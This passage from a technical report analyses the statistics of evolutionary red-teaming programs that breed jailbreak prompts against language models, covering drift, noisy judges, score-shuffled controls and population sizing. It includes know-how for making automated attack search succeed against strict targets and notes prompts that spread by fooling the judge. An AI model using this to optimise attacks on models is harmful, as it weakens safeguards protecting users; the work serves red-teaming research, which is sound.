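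An analyst who re-evaluates many ancestors may also find one that beats the final prompt and conclude that the run discarded its best attack. This is usually the winner's curse again. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the final prompts of 12 optimisation runs with the best of the 5 to 17 candidates in each run's archive. The best candidate seemed 0.021 better on the test data. After a correction for picking the best of several noisy estimates, the difference was −0.001, and a difference above 0.011 was unlikely. One way to correct for this is to pick the best candidate on half of the test data and measure it on the other half.

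Researchers who study archives apply a version of this test to every cell at once. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive built from single evaluations "illusory". It scores every entry several more times and builds a corrected archive from the averages. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports the loss between the original and corrected archives as a measure of reproducibility. The search never uses the new scores, because selecting on them would again favor entries that scored well by chance. The loss can be large. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, most entries in an archive that keeps the best single score can be mediocre ones that got lucky.

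### The two Price terms

Re-evaluation shows whether the parents were better than average, and the Price equation measures how much that contributed to the change in average score. As before, the selection term is the parents' average score, weighted by offspring, minus the whole generation's average. Rewriting accounts for the rest of the change. For the invented run, the two sets of scores give very different values for these two terms.

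| Step | Selection, in-loop scores | Rewriting, in-loop scores | Selection, re-evaluated | Rewriting, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 to 1 | +0.150 | −0.150 | −0.020 | +0.010 |
| Generation 1 to 2 | +0.150 | −0.125 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Total | +0.300 | −0.275 | −0.015 | +0.005 |

Someone who used the in-loop scores would wrongly conclude that selection was very strong and that the rewriting model kept ruining good prompts. The same responses that raised a candidate's score also gave it offspring, so its luck counts towards the selection term. Its offspring get new responses and lose that luck, and the loss appears in the equation as damage from rewriting.

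The two biases cancel in the total, so a generation's average in-loop score is a fair measure of its judged success as long as the log includes every candidate. Only the split between the terms is wrong, though it can be off by a large factor. In the earlier example of 30 candidates with one verdict each, two-way tournaments would give an in-loop selection term of about 0.24 per generation, of which only about 0.006 is real (calculated here).

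Splitting the in-loop responses into two halves doesn't help either, because both halves influenced which candidates reproduced. The analyst needs responses that the selection step never used.

Even with fresh scores, the selection term is partly due to chance in which candidates reproduced. To see how much chance could have contributed, the analyst can shuffle the offspring numbers within each generation and recalculate the term. In the invented run, the program could have picked its two parents in six ways in each generation, or 36 ways over both generations, and 31 of these would have given a selection term at least as high as the observed one. The program's choices were therefore no better than random ones, though a run this small could only reveal very strong selection.

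Larger runs need many responses in total, but not many per candidate. For the population of 30, about 22 fresh responses per candidate reduce the measurement error to the size of the effect of chance in who reproduces, and further responses help less. Over 30 generations, the expected selection term would then be about 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.16 (calculated here, assuming that rewriting keeps restoring the variation). So one run of this size may not give a clear answer, even with a fairly good judge and nearly 20,000 responses.

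A positive selection term, if it holds up, means that rewriting didn't produce the whole gain, but it doesn't show why the better prompts had more offspring. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the Price equation is an identity that requires no causal assumptions. If a program rewards novelty, and novel prompts happen to be better attacks in that run, the selection term will be positive even if the judge is worthless.

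In a program like AutoRISE, each step has only two candidates, the champion and its edited version, so applying the same idea means re-evaluating both and counting how often the program kept the better one. This requires the rejected versions, which is another reason to save them.

### Do offspring inherit success?

An analyst can test whether offspring inherit their parents' success by plotting each offspring's re-evaluated success against its parent's and fitting a line. The slope measures how much of a parent's advantage its offspring keep, from none at 0 to all at 1.

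Errors in the parents' scores reduce the slope of the line. If the true slope is 0.8 and *p* has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected slope is 0.72 with 200 responses per parent, 0.25 with ten, and about 0.04 with one (calculated here). A low slope may therefore result from poor inheritance or from too few responses per parent.

A high slope can also be misleading. When candidates target different harmful requests, some requests are easier than others, and offspring usually inherit the request along with the wording. Success then looks heritable, but selection is mainly moving the population towards easy requests. Comparing parents and offspring on the same requests avoids this.

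A cruder version needs only the log. An offspring's in-loop score comes from new responses, so its parent's luck doesn't affect it. In the invented run, the parents' in-loop scores were 0.15 above average in each generation, or 0.30 in total, while the generations' average scores rose by only 0.025. The offspring kept about 8% of their parents' apparent advantage, a ratio breeders call the realised heritability. It counts heritable judge errors as success and includes any general effect of rewriting, but a value near zero over many generations is a useful warning of drift.

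Some studies of evolutionary search report how often offspring outscore their parents. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) calls this the local refinement rate and finds that the models that work best in such searches make frequent small improvements. The rate is a sensible measure when scores are exact. With a noisy judge, the parents' scores are too high because selection favors candidates that the judge overrated. If all candidates are equally good and each parent won a tournament of three, an offspring outscores its parent only a quarter of the time, even though rewriting has not made the candidates worse (calculated here, assuming that scores never tie).

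Real lineage data of this kind are rare. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that evolve training algorithms for language models, keeping three parents in each round. Of the 62 parents with traceable descendants, 43 had a descendant that scored higher than they did. A parent with many descendants has many chances to produce one higher score by chance, so this count alone doesn't establish inheritance.

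The paper also compared pairs of parents from the same round. In 26 of 50 pairs, the pair's best descendant came from the lower-scoring parent, so the scores predicted a parent's later value about as well as chance. Noise could explain this, but so could two other factors. All these parents had already passed selection, which leaves little difference between them, and the lower-scoring parent may have had more descendants.

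### Comparing the family tree with a score-shuffled control

The tests so far need scores, but the shape of the family tree also contains some information. It shows how many descendants each seed has and how many generations back the whole population shares an ancestor. To interpret it, an analyst needs to know what the tree would look like if the scores were uninformative.

A score-shuffled control provides this. In each generation, a simulation randomly reassigns the recorded scores among the candidates and applies the program's real selection rule. The simulation needs no responses from the target, so an analyst can repeat it a thousand times and see where the real run falls among the results. If the program stores scores for life, as ToxSearch does, each candidate should get its shuffled score at birth and keep it. Otherwise the control leaves out prompts that keep being selected as parents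 for the rest of the run because of one lucky score.

Picking parents uniformly at random is the wrong control, because it removes the extra drift that selection on noise causes as well as selection itself. With 30 candidates and uniform parents, the expected time to a common ancestor is about 2*N*e, or 60, generations, and only one run in 20 would take fewer than about 24 (calculated here). A program that breeds from its top five scorers takes only about ten generations, even with a worthless judge. Compared with the uniform control, nearly every such run would look like strong selection.

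The idea of a control without selection comes from artificial life, the study of evolving computer simulations. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested John Holland's Echo, in which simulated agents fight, trade and reproduce. For each run they built a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happened at the same times as in the real run, but the agents that reproduced or died were chosen uniformly at random. If genotypes lasted longer in Echo than in the shadow, Bedau and colleagues took this as evidence of adaptation.

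At settings where agents rarely interacted and taxes on their resources were low, Echo's genotypes lasted about as long as the shadow's. Births, deaths and mutations went on as usual, and a casual observer would have seen a population evolving.

In *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999) replaced the tailor-made neutral shadows with one general model that needs only a few settings, such as population size and mutation rate. It closely matched the shadows of two other simulations. Populations under selection had much less diversity than those in either kind of neutral model.

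All of these models choose parents uniformly. That may be adequate where reproduction involves no noisy scoring, but it misses any luck that gives some individuals many more offspring than others. The shadow model in Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* is closer to what red-teaming needs. It takes the real changes in the species' numbers at each step and randomly reassigns them among the species. Large and small changes stay as common as in the real run, but no species benefits consistently. Shuffling scores among prompts has the same effect in red-teaming.

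A control also needs checking. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes a shadow model as an experimental control. One of his simulations had no selection, and its results were identical to its shadow's, as they should be. A red-teaming developer could check a control the same way, by giving a test run random scores and confirming that the shuffled trees look like the real one.

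Within a single generation, the real and shuffled trees have the same shape because the same scores produce the same numbers of offspring. Over several generations, they differ only if the descendants of high-scoring prompts also tend to score high. The test therefore detects inherited success with the judge, even when that success comes from a phrase that reliably fools the judge.

The test also has little power to detect selection. To be faster than 95% of neutral takeovers, a takeover must finish within about 0.8*N*e generations, or about 18 for two-way tournaments among 30 candidates. Ignoring chance, a new variant needs a selection coefficient of nearly 0.4 to go from one copy to 29 in that time (calculated here), whereas the better prompts in earlier examples had 0.08. Clearly beating the shuffled control is therefore good evidence of very strong selection for something, but failing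 to beat it is little evidence that selection was absent.

When crossover gives every candidate two parents, a candidate's number of ancestors roughly doubles with each generation back, so a population of 30 can share an ancestor after about five generations whether or not selection works. To account for this, the analyst should either use the program's crossover rule in the simulation or trace only the parent that contributed most of the text.

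### Tracking one feature over time

Sometimes an analyst cares about a feature, such as a phrase or a type of framing, and wants to know whether it spread by selection. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised the frequency increment test for the same question about genes. It doesn't require the population size. Let *v*ᵢ be the feature's share of the population at time *t*ᵢ. Each change in share is rescaled as

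*Y*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ₋₁) / √(2*v*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *v*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁))

Under drift alone, these values have a mean of zero and roughly equal variance, because the denominator allows for the fact that shares near one half fluctuate more. An ordinary *t*-test then checks whether their mean differs from zero:

*t* = *Ȳ* / √(*S*²/*L*)

Here *Ȳ* is the mean of the *L* values, *S*² is their variance, and the test has *L* − 1 degrees of freedom. It needs at least three time points.

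Suppose a phrase appears in 10, 13, 12, 16, 19 and 21 of 30 prompts over six generations. The rescaled changes are 0.150, −0.048, 0.192, 0.142 and 0.098. Their mean is 0.107 and *t* is 2.58, which gives a *p*-value of 0.06. Although the phrase rose from a third of the population to 70%, the test can't rule out drift at the usual 0.05 threshold.

In simulations with a population of 10,000, Feder and colleagues found that the test had good power once *N* times *s* exceeded about 10. The test also loses power when selection is very strong, because the feature reaches 100% so quickly that the later data contain no information. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) repeats both warnings for linguists who use the test.

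Red-teaming populations are far smaller. With 30 candidates, *s* = 0.08 and a feature that stays in about half of the population, the test would detect selection about 10% of the time over ten generations and 21% over 30. Even without selection, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Pooling the changes from ten separate runs of ten generations would raise the power to about 58%. These figures are this report's own calculations, and they are optimistic because in a small population the feature will often drift far from one half or disappear.

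The test easily misses real selection in biological data. In one experiment on a virus evolving at rising temperatures, it gave a significant result for only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial. Each sample had at most ten viruses, and beneficial mutations were competing with one another. In yeast, the test found selection on two of three mutations that other evidence suggests were beneficial, and only after Feder and colleagues cut the series down to stretches they chose. *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model* calls the choice of those stretches arbitrary.

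The test worked much better on larger populations. In another yeast experiment, it rejected neutrality for all populations that went through bottlenecks of about 10,000 cells or more, but for only about 34% of those with bottlenecks of about 1,000.

A significant result can have causes other than selection. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, points out that the test assumes a constant population size, so it doesn't suit growing populations like ToxSearch's. Nishino's remedy is to compare the gene with others that are known to be neutral and vary independently. This would be hard to do with prompts, because a prompt's features are inherited together. A harmless greeting in a successful prompt spreads as fast as whatever makes the prompt succeed, and the test would show selection for both.

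The rewriting model can also spread a feature by adding it to prompts that lack it. If an analyst tests 50 neutral features from one run, two or three will probably look significant, so choosing the feature before the run starts is much safer.

### Replicate runs and the mutation-only control

Drift takes separate runs in different directions, so results that repeat across runs are evidence against it. Shelar and Desell ran each version of ToxSearch-S ten times from the same 50 seeds, which is the right design for checking this. The runs varied so much that the 95% intervals for the differences between their two ways of forming species all included zero. Some of this variation could be drift. But they compared in-loop scores and left repeated sampling of responses to future work, so the runs' true success may have varied less than their scores. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem in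 their study of agents by scoring every final text many times.

An analyst with ancestry records can also check which seed's descendants took over each run. If 50 seeds are equally good and one seed's line takes over each run, the chance that any seed wins three or more of ten runs is only about 4% (calculated here). A seed that does so very probably had an advantage with the judge, though the judge's scores may have been wrong.

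Repeated features are weaker evidence of selection than repeated seeds, because the rewriting model can produce them without any selection. Gurkan and colleagues showed this in *Mutation Without Variation* with chains of program rewrites made without selection. The chains covered 50 wordings of the rewriting instruction, and in 87% of the chains, over 93% of mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The typical chain produced about ten distinct structures, and many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

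The amount of repetition depended on details that most developers would ignore, and instructions that looked alike could behave very differently. In 30 repeats of each of four instructions, one instruction produced an average of 140 structures per chain and another produced 1.7, and repeats of the same instruction gave similar results. Across seven models, the number of structures per chain ranged from 1 to 225, but each model had only one chain per instruction.

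The main results are counts of repeats within a chain, so they don't show that separate chains converge. Gurkan and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Perez and colleagues, who found that when language models repeatedly rewrote one another's text, properties such as toxicity and positivity moved towards equilibrium values. If attack prompts behave similarly, the prompts in ten runs could all become more toxic, or all take on the same tone, without any selection by the judge.

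A mutation-only control can test whether a feature could have spread without selection. The developer uses the same seeds, rewriting model and instructions as the real run but accepts every valid rewrite, building chains with as many steps as the real lineages. If a feature becomes as common in these chains as in the real run, selection isn't needed to explain it. Re-evaluating the last attack in each chain also shows how much rewriting alone improves the attacks.

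If the rewriting model normally sees the judge's scores or comments, the control should include a second set of chains that keeps this feedback but still accepts every rewrite. The difference between the two sets is the effect of feedback, and any gain in the real run beyond both sets is more likely to come from selection.

### Telling the explanations apart

A run can combine several of these processes, and most of the signatures in the table are distinguishable from noise only with enough data. "Fresh judged score" means the original judge's score on new responses, and "true success" means success according to human labels or a judge that doesn't share the original judge's weaknesses.

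| Explanation | Fresh judged score of the surviving line | True success along the line | Selection term from re-evaluated *p* | Family tree against score-shuffled runs | Replicate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Falls back to about the level of discarded candidates | Wanders without a trend | Within the shuffled range | Similar | Different seeds and features win |
| Real selection | Stays above discarded candidates | Rises | Positive | Faster takeover if selection is strong | True success rises in most runs |
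| Selection for judge error | Stays high | Flat or falling | Near zero or negative | Faster takeover if selection is strong | The same features win, but only judged success rises |
| Mutation bias | Changes as in mutation-only chains | Changes as in mutation-only chains | Near zero; the change is in the rewriting term | Similar | The same features appear in lines from different seeds |
| Frozen archive | Falls if the stored scores were lucky; otherwise stays tied | Stops changing because no new entries get in | Near zero, since newcomers no longer replace anything | No turnover late in the run | Contents depend on which prompt reached each cell first |

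## What judge accuracy, target strictness and population size a run needs

Before a run starts, a developer can estimate whether selection has a realistic chance of outweighing drift. The estimate depends on the judge's discrimination *J*, how much the candidates differ in *p*, and how many candidates the program has the budget to score. No published source gives these requirements, so the numbers below are worked out here from the earlier results unless a source is named.

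### How many candidates a run must score

Suppose a program uses two-way tournaments with one yes-or-no verdict per candidate. Selection then raises the average *p* by an expected *J* · Var(*p*) per generation. Chance in which candidates reproduce moves the average up or down, with a variance of Var(*p*)/*N*e per generation. Assume that rewriting keeps Var(*p*) constant and doesn't change *p* on average. After *T* generations,

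expected gain = *T* · *J* · Var(*p*)

standard deviation of the random change = √(*T* · Var(*p*) / *N*e)

The gain exceeds two standard deviations once

*T* > 4 / (*N*e · *J*² · Var(*p*))

At that point, about 98% of runs would have a higher average *p* than they started with. After a quarter as many generations, the gain equals one standard deviation, which is roughly where drift stops dominating a run.

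For a population of 30 with an *N*e of 24 (the lowest value for a yes-or-no judge under this rule) and a standard deviation of *p* of 0.05, the run needs about 104 generations when *J* = 0.8. When *J* = 0.14, the lower figure from the audit of judges under attack, the formula gives about 3,400 generations.

The second number is misleading, because by then the average *p* would have risen by 4/(*N*e · *J*), or 1.19, and a probability can't rise by more than 1. A population of 30 with that judge therefore can't meet the standard. If the average starts at 0.35, the population needs at least 55 candidates, and probably many more, since variation shrinks as *p* approaches 1. With *J* = 0.8, the required rise for a population of 30 is 0.21, which is possible.

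The total number of scored candidates is *N* times *T*. Since *N*e is about 0.8*N*, the population size cancels out and the total is about 5/(*J*² · Var(*p*)). Halving either *J* or the standard deviation of *p* quadruples the total.

| *J* | Standard deviation of *p* | Candidates scored in total | Generations at *N* = 30 | At *N* = 100 | At *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 780 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
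| 0.8 | 0.05 | 3,100 | 104 | 31 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 78,000 | 2,600 | 780 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 3,100 | 104 | 31 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 12,500 | 420 | 125 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 310,000 | 10,400 | 3,100 | 1,040 |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 26,000 | impossible | 255 | 85 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 100,000 | impossible | 1,020 | 340 |
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 2.6 million | impossible | 25,500 | 8,500 |

The rows with a standard deviation of 0.01 represent a strict target. They slightly overstate the total number of candidates needed, because drift is slower when the judge reports few successes. If *p* averages 0.01 and the false-positive rate *b* is 0.1, *N*e is about 0.91*N* and a run with a judge of *J* = 0.8 needs about 69,000 candidates. That is still 22 times the 3,100 needed when the standard deviation is 0.05.

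For a small population, even 69,000 may be too high. With 30 candidates, the average *p* would have to climb from 0.01 to about 0.19 before the gain was clear. Selection would be slow at first, when hardly any prompts work, but long before the average reached 0.19, some prompts would work fairly often, the candidates would differ more, and selection would speed up.

ToxSearch-S scores 2,000 prompts per run, and Mitra's study scored about 900. With *J* = 0.8, the first budget would be enough if the standard deviation of *p* stayed above about 0.06, and the second if it stayed above about 0.09. These thresholds are only rough guides because both programs select differently from the one assumed here, but they suggest that such budgets are adequate early in a run and too small once the survivors resemble one another.

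To use the table, a developer has to measure *J* and the spread of *p*. *J* is easier to measure. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the estimate of *J* for a judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.04. The responses should come from late in a similar run, because judges are less accurate on the responses a search finds. To measure the spread, the developer could draw 20 responses from each of 50 seed prompts. This would clearly reveal a standard deviation of 0.2 but not one of 0.05, because chance variation with 20 responses per prompt alone produces a larger spread than 0.05.

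### What a larger population is good for

For a fixed number of scored candidates, a small population gets more generations. Scoring 3,100 candidates in a population of 30 gives an expected gain of 0.21, while a population of 300 gives 0.021. The random change is also ten times smaller in the larger population, so the ratio of gain to random change is the same in both. The apparent advantage of small populations comes only from the formula's assumption that Var(*p*) stays constant.

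Small populations keep less variation. Suppose each rewrite changes *p* by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, and offspring otherwise inherit their parent's *p*. Drift removes a share 1/*N*e of the variance per generation and rewriting adds 0.0001, so the variance settles at about *N*e × 0.0001, ignoring selection. That is a standard deviation of 0.049 for a population of 30 and 0.089 for a population of 100. With this variation, the larger population needs about 1,000 scored candidates and the smaller one needs 3,300. The variation takes on the order of *N*e generations to build up, so a short run benefits only if its seeds are already diverse.

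A larger population also helps rare improvements spread, because it can start with more copies of them. With *s* = 0.08, a single new copy of a better variant has about a 12% chance of taking over, whether the population is 30 or 300. But if one seed in 30 has the variant, a population of 300 starts with ten copies, which raises the chance to about 72%.

A larger population is also better at keeping an improvement once it has spread. With *s* = 0.014, a better variant is only 1.9 times as likely to take over a population of 30 as one that is worse by the same amount. The ratio is 9 in a population of 100 and about 800 in a population of 300. A ratio of at least ten requires a population larger than about 1.44/*s*, where *s* is *J* times the difference in *p*. For a difference of 0.05, the minimum is about 37 candidates with *J* = 0.8, 73 with *J* = 0.4, and 207 with *J* = 0.14. For a difference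 of 0.01 on a strict target, it is about 180 even with *J* = 0.8.

### More candidates or more responses per candidate

A program can draw several responses from each candidate instead of adding candidates, and decide tournaments by how many responses the judge marks as successes. The table compares two ways to spend 300 responses per generation. The judge has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The moderate target has an average *p* of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the strict target has an average *p* of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Gains and random changes are in percentage points of average *p* per generation.

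| Use of 300 responses | Moderate target: expected gain | Moderate target: typical random change | Strict target: expected gain | Strict target: typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, one response each | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.008 | 0.060 |
| 30 candidates, ten responses each | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.043 | 0.21 |

If the number of generations is fixed, say because rewriting is slow, ten responses each are better than one. They raise the expected gain 3.5 times on the moderate target and 5.4 times on the strict one. The gain also stands out from chance slightly more on the moderate target and noticeably more on the strict one, where single verdicts leave most contests tied. Meeting the two-standard-deviation threshold takes about 2,600 responses instead of 3,100 on the moderate target, and 28,000 instead of 69,000 on the strict one.

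If responses use most of a run's resources and extra generations use little, one response per candidate is better, because ten responses use ten times as much and raise the gain by less than ten times. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) analysed the same trade-off in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* and found that less accurate evaluations sometimes make a search more efficient. They tested the idea on aligning digital images. A red-teaming program also needs a rewriting call for every new candidate, but not for every extra response, which somewhat strengthens the case for repeated responses.

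In *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, Goldberg, Deb and Clark give a rule for how large a population must be to choose correctly between competing "building blocks", the partial solutions that a genetic algorithm combines. The main noise in the rule comes from the rest of the solution, since a good building block may sit in a bad candidate, but they also extend the rule to noisy scores. The rule was conservative on five test functions, where populations of the recommended size did at least as well as predicted. With smaller populations, they write, the quality of the result is "largely left to chance" or to later repairs by mutation.

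By the same reasoning, prompts can require a large population. Suppose half of the candidates have a phrase that raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.4, and the judge has *J* = 0.8. The population then needs about 590 candidates for the phrase's advantage to exceed two standard deviations of the noise in a single generation. A run with many generations can use fewer, because selection doesn't have to favor the phrase in every generation.

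Goldberg and colleagues assume a problem of bounded difficulty, in which crossover can recombine good parts. Mitra's program, which swaps components of an attack, comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt may not preserve the parts, and a phrase that helps in one prompt may do nothing in another.

Rattray and Shapiro showed that a larger population can cancel noise under weak Boltzmann selection, and worked out how to do this with the least computation. Their program scores each candidate on a batch of test cases. A smaller batch takes less computation but gives noisier scores, so the population has to grow by a factor of e^((*βσ*)²) to compensate. Total computation is lowest when *βσ* = 1, which makes the population e, or about 2.7, times the size needed without noise. In simulations of a simple learning problem, a population of 163 with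 batches of this size closely matched a population of 60 with exact scores.

This result requires bell-shaped noise, a fresh batch for every evaluation, and a selection strength that doesn't depend on the measured scores. The noise in an average of many verdicts can be close to bell-shaped, and a program can draw fresh requests for each evaluation. But with tournaments and top-five cut-offs, noise also weakens selection, and adding candidates doesn't restore it. A red-teaming program would have to use Boltzmann selection on a fixed schedule to get the full benefit.

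### What the theorems assume

Theorists have proved results about noise mostly on artificial problems. The simplest is OneMax, where a solution is a string of *n* bits and its score is the number of ones. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, study a program that keeps one parent and creates several offspring per round by flipping random bits. The program scores a copy of each string in which noise has flipped further random bits. They prove that the program takes at most a constant factor longer than it would without noise if it creates at least a constant times the logarithm of *n* offspring per round.

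The proof resembles the breeder's equation. If a bit in the scored copy differs from the parent, either mutation or noise flipped it. When both flip bits at the same rate, about half of the apparent progress is real, and the offspring keep that half. The required number of offspring is logarithmic, but the constant matters. For 100 bits, with mutation and noise each flipping one bit on average, the constant in the proof gives about 63 offspring. Fewer may be enough in practice.

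Prompt search doesn't meet the main assumptions. Every bit in OneMax helps by the same amount whatever the other bits are, which is unlikely for the parts of a prompt. The noise also leaves a fixed share of strings untouched, so some offspring in a large group get exactly the right score. But a single yes-or-no verdict gives a prompt's exact *p* only when *p* is 0 or 1 and the judge is perfect.

Adding Gaussian noise to every score models red-teaming more closely, and the evidence for this kind of noise favours repeated scoring. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier proofs for OneMax with high levels of this noise. An algorithm that keeps a population and replaces its worst-scoring member needs more than polynomial time, while one that keeps a single solution and averages enough scores needs only polynomial time.

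A harder test problem, LeadingOnes, counts the ones before the first zero, so the program has to get the bits right in order, and one mistake can undo a lot of progress. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (Sudholt, 2018) shows that a program that keeps a single champion and re-scores it becomes very slow once the chance of a noisy evaluation is well above (log *n*)/*n*². For 100 bits, that is roughly one evaluation in 2,000, ignoring constants. With at least 3.42 log *n* offspring per round, the program tolerates much more noise. Attacks whose steps depend on one another may resemble LeadingOnes, which is a reason to be wary of single-champion designs.

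Sudholt also constructs a landscape with many local peaks, where noise helps because it lets the program leave a peak and follow the overall slope. Removing all noise therefore isn't always best, but a red-teaming developer can't easily tell when noise is helping.

Qian and colleagues prove that resampling (averaging repeated scores) can fail completely. In their clearest example, the noise replaces a OneMax score *f* with 2*n* − *f* half of the time. The average is then *n* for every string, so no number of repeats can distinguish a good string from a bad one. The program discards the best string only if it appears worse than all the others, so a population of 3 log *n* solves the problem quickly, though one whose size stays constant as *n* grows does not.

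This example doesn't carry over to yes-or-no judging, where a candidate's *q* determines the whole distribution of its verdicts. Two candidates with the same average therefore have the same distribution, and selection in a population can't separate them either. If *J* is zero, neither more candidates nor more responses will help.

Their other example, which is more relevant, uses LeadingOnes with noise that flips one random bit before every scoring. Without resampling, the program needs exponential time. Averaging about 4*n*⁴(log *n*)/15 scores, which is thousands for ten bits, reduces this to polynomial time, but averaging *n*⁵ or more makes it exponential again. The time goes back up because the noise gives two strings next to the best one a higher average score than the best string itself. Averaging more scores makes this wrong ranking more reliable, and the same happens when a judge's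 errors are repeatable.

Most theory of noisy search excludes judges with a consistent bias. Jin and Branke (2005), in a survey of evolutionary optimisation under uncertainty, describe noisy fitness as a fixed true value plus a random error, which they say theorists often take to be normally distributed with a mean of zero. A judge that consistently overrates a solemn tone doesn't fit that description. None of the population sizes above corrects for such a bias, and a larger run selects more reliably for whatever the judge overrates.

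### Remedies and what each one changes

Remedies differ most on a strict target, because many contests then end in ties. The table shows how many responses a program needs to meet the two-standard-deviation standard when *p* averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The judge's true-positive rate is 0.9 throughout.

| Design | False-positive rate *b* | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way tournaments, one response each | 0.1 | 69,000 |
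| Two-way tournaments, one response each | 0.01 | 51,000 |
| Two-way tournaments, ten responses each | 0.1 | 28,000 |
| Only judged successes breed | 0.1 | 6,800 |
| Only judged successes breed | 0.01 | 950 |

**A judge with fewer false positives** raises *J* and lowers the average judged success probability *q̄*. In two-way tournaments, only the small rise in *J* matters much. When only judged successes breed, the required number is 4*q̄*/(*J*² · Var(*p*)), so lowering *q̄* reduces it greatly. The last row of the table is equivalent to a single generation of 950 candidates, in which about 18 are judged successful and about half of those are real successes. This doesn't work with 30 candidates, because most generations would have no judged success.

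Reducing false positives usually means missing more harm. That trade-off is often worthwhile on a strict target, unless the judge keeps missing the same kind of harm, so that the developer doesn't see a weakness. Breeding from only 18 prompts for many generations also makes the population drift quickly.

**Graded scores** reduce ties. With *b* = 0.1 on the strict target, about 81% of two-way contests are ties when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, and a finer scale gives the program a basis for choosing in those contests. This takes little extra work if the judge already produces a score. Like partial credit, a finer scale helps only if the higher-scoring failures tend to have successful offspring. Graded scores also favour candidates with erratic scores when the cut-off is strict.

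**Easier intermediate targets** increase Var(*p*). The developer first runs the search on a model that complies more often, then moves the population to the strict target. If the standard deviation of *p* is 0.05 on the easier model, selection there needs only about 3,100 candidates to produce a clear gain. The gain on the strict target also depends on *ρ*, the correlation between a prompt's success on the two models, so a clear gain there needs about 3,100/*ρ*² candidates. This is about 12,500 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 78,000 at *ρ* = 0.2, where the easier stage has no benefit. Apart from needing a second model, the main difficulty is checking *ρ*, because nearly every prompt fails on the strict target. The easier stage may also remove the few prompts that would have worked on the strict target.

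**Re-scoring elites** limits how long a lucky score can last, but it requires more scoring. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) explains that a program keeping one solution must then score both the parent and the offspring each round, instead of just the offspring.

Re-scoring can also make a run less robust to noise. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) prove that a single-champion program that never re-scores its champion solves LeadingOnes in time proportional to *n*², as it would without noise, even if noise affects a constant share of evaluations. In the simplest version, with noise in half of all evaluations, their upper bound is about 6*n*² rounds. The same program with re-scoring tolerates only the tiny amounts of noise in Sudholt's result.

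This is because a re-scored champion risks an unlucky score in every round and may then lose to something worse. A champion that keeps an undeserved high score delays the search only until an offspring earns that score, and on LeadingOnes such an offspring is usually a small change away. In red-teaming, there may be no such offspring nearby, because a false positive can get the highest possible score even when no similar prompt has a high *p*. No newcomer can then beat it, and if the program accepts ties, the next prompt judged a success replaces it, whether or not that success is real.

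Averaging the new verdicts with the old ones, instead of replacing them, is a sensible compromise. The example judge returns "no" on 58% of fresh responses to a prompt with *p* = 0.4, so a program that uses only the latest verdict will often discard that prompt. Re-scoring only the few best candidates reduces computation, but the final prompts still need a separate re-evaluation.

**A statistical test before acceptance** lowers the chance that a useless change survives. PACE, the test that ZayxShawn proposes, works like a series of bets with a starting stake of 1. The program tries the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and halves it whenever only the old one does. The program accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version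 is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

The program can check the stake after every task without invalidating the 5% limit, so it can stop early. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, PACE used 1,712 paired evaluations, while accepting every apparent improvement used 2,080. Qian and colleagues offer some theoretical support for adjusting the number of samples this way, by constructing a problem on which adaptive sampling works but neither a fixed number of samples nor a population does.

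However, the test misses small gains. When the available improvement was about 18 percentage points, PACE kept 14 of them on average, but attack prompts can differ by less than that. Suppose the new prompt has *p* = 0.4, the old one has *p* = 0.3, the judge has *J* = 0.8 and verdicts are independent. The new prompt then wins only 58% of the decisive comparisons. With bets of half the stake, the stake grows in the long run only if the new prompt wins more than 63%. PACE would therefore accept this improvement at most about a third of the time, even with unlimited responses.

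Smaller bets fix this but take longer. With the best bet size for this example, about 17% of the stake, the test needs roughly 440 responses from each prompt. If the new prompt has *p* = 0.8 and the old one *p* = 0.1, the original bets need only about 14 responses from each. PACE therefore works well for finding a large improvement among many useless edits, but poorly for accumulating small improvements.

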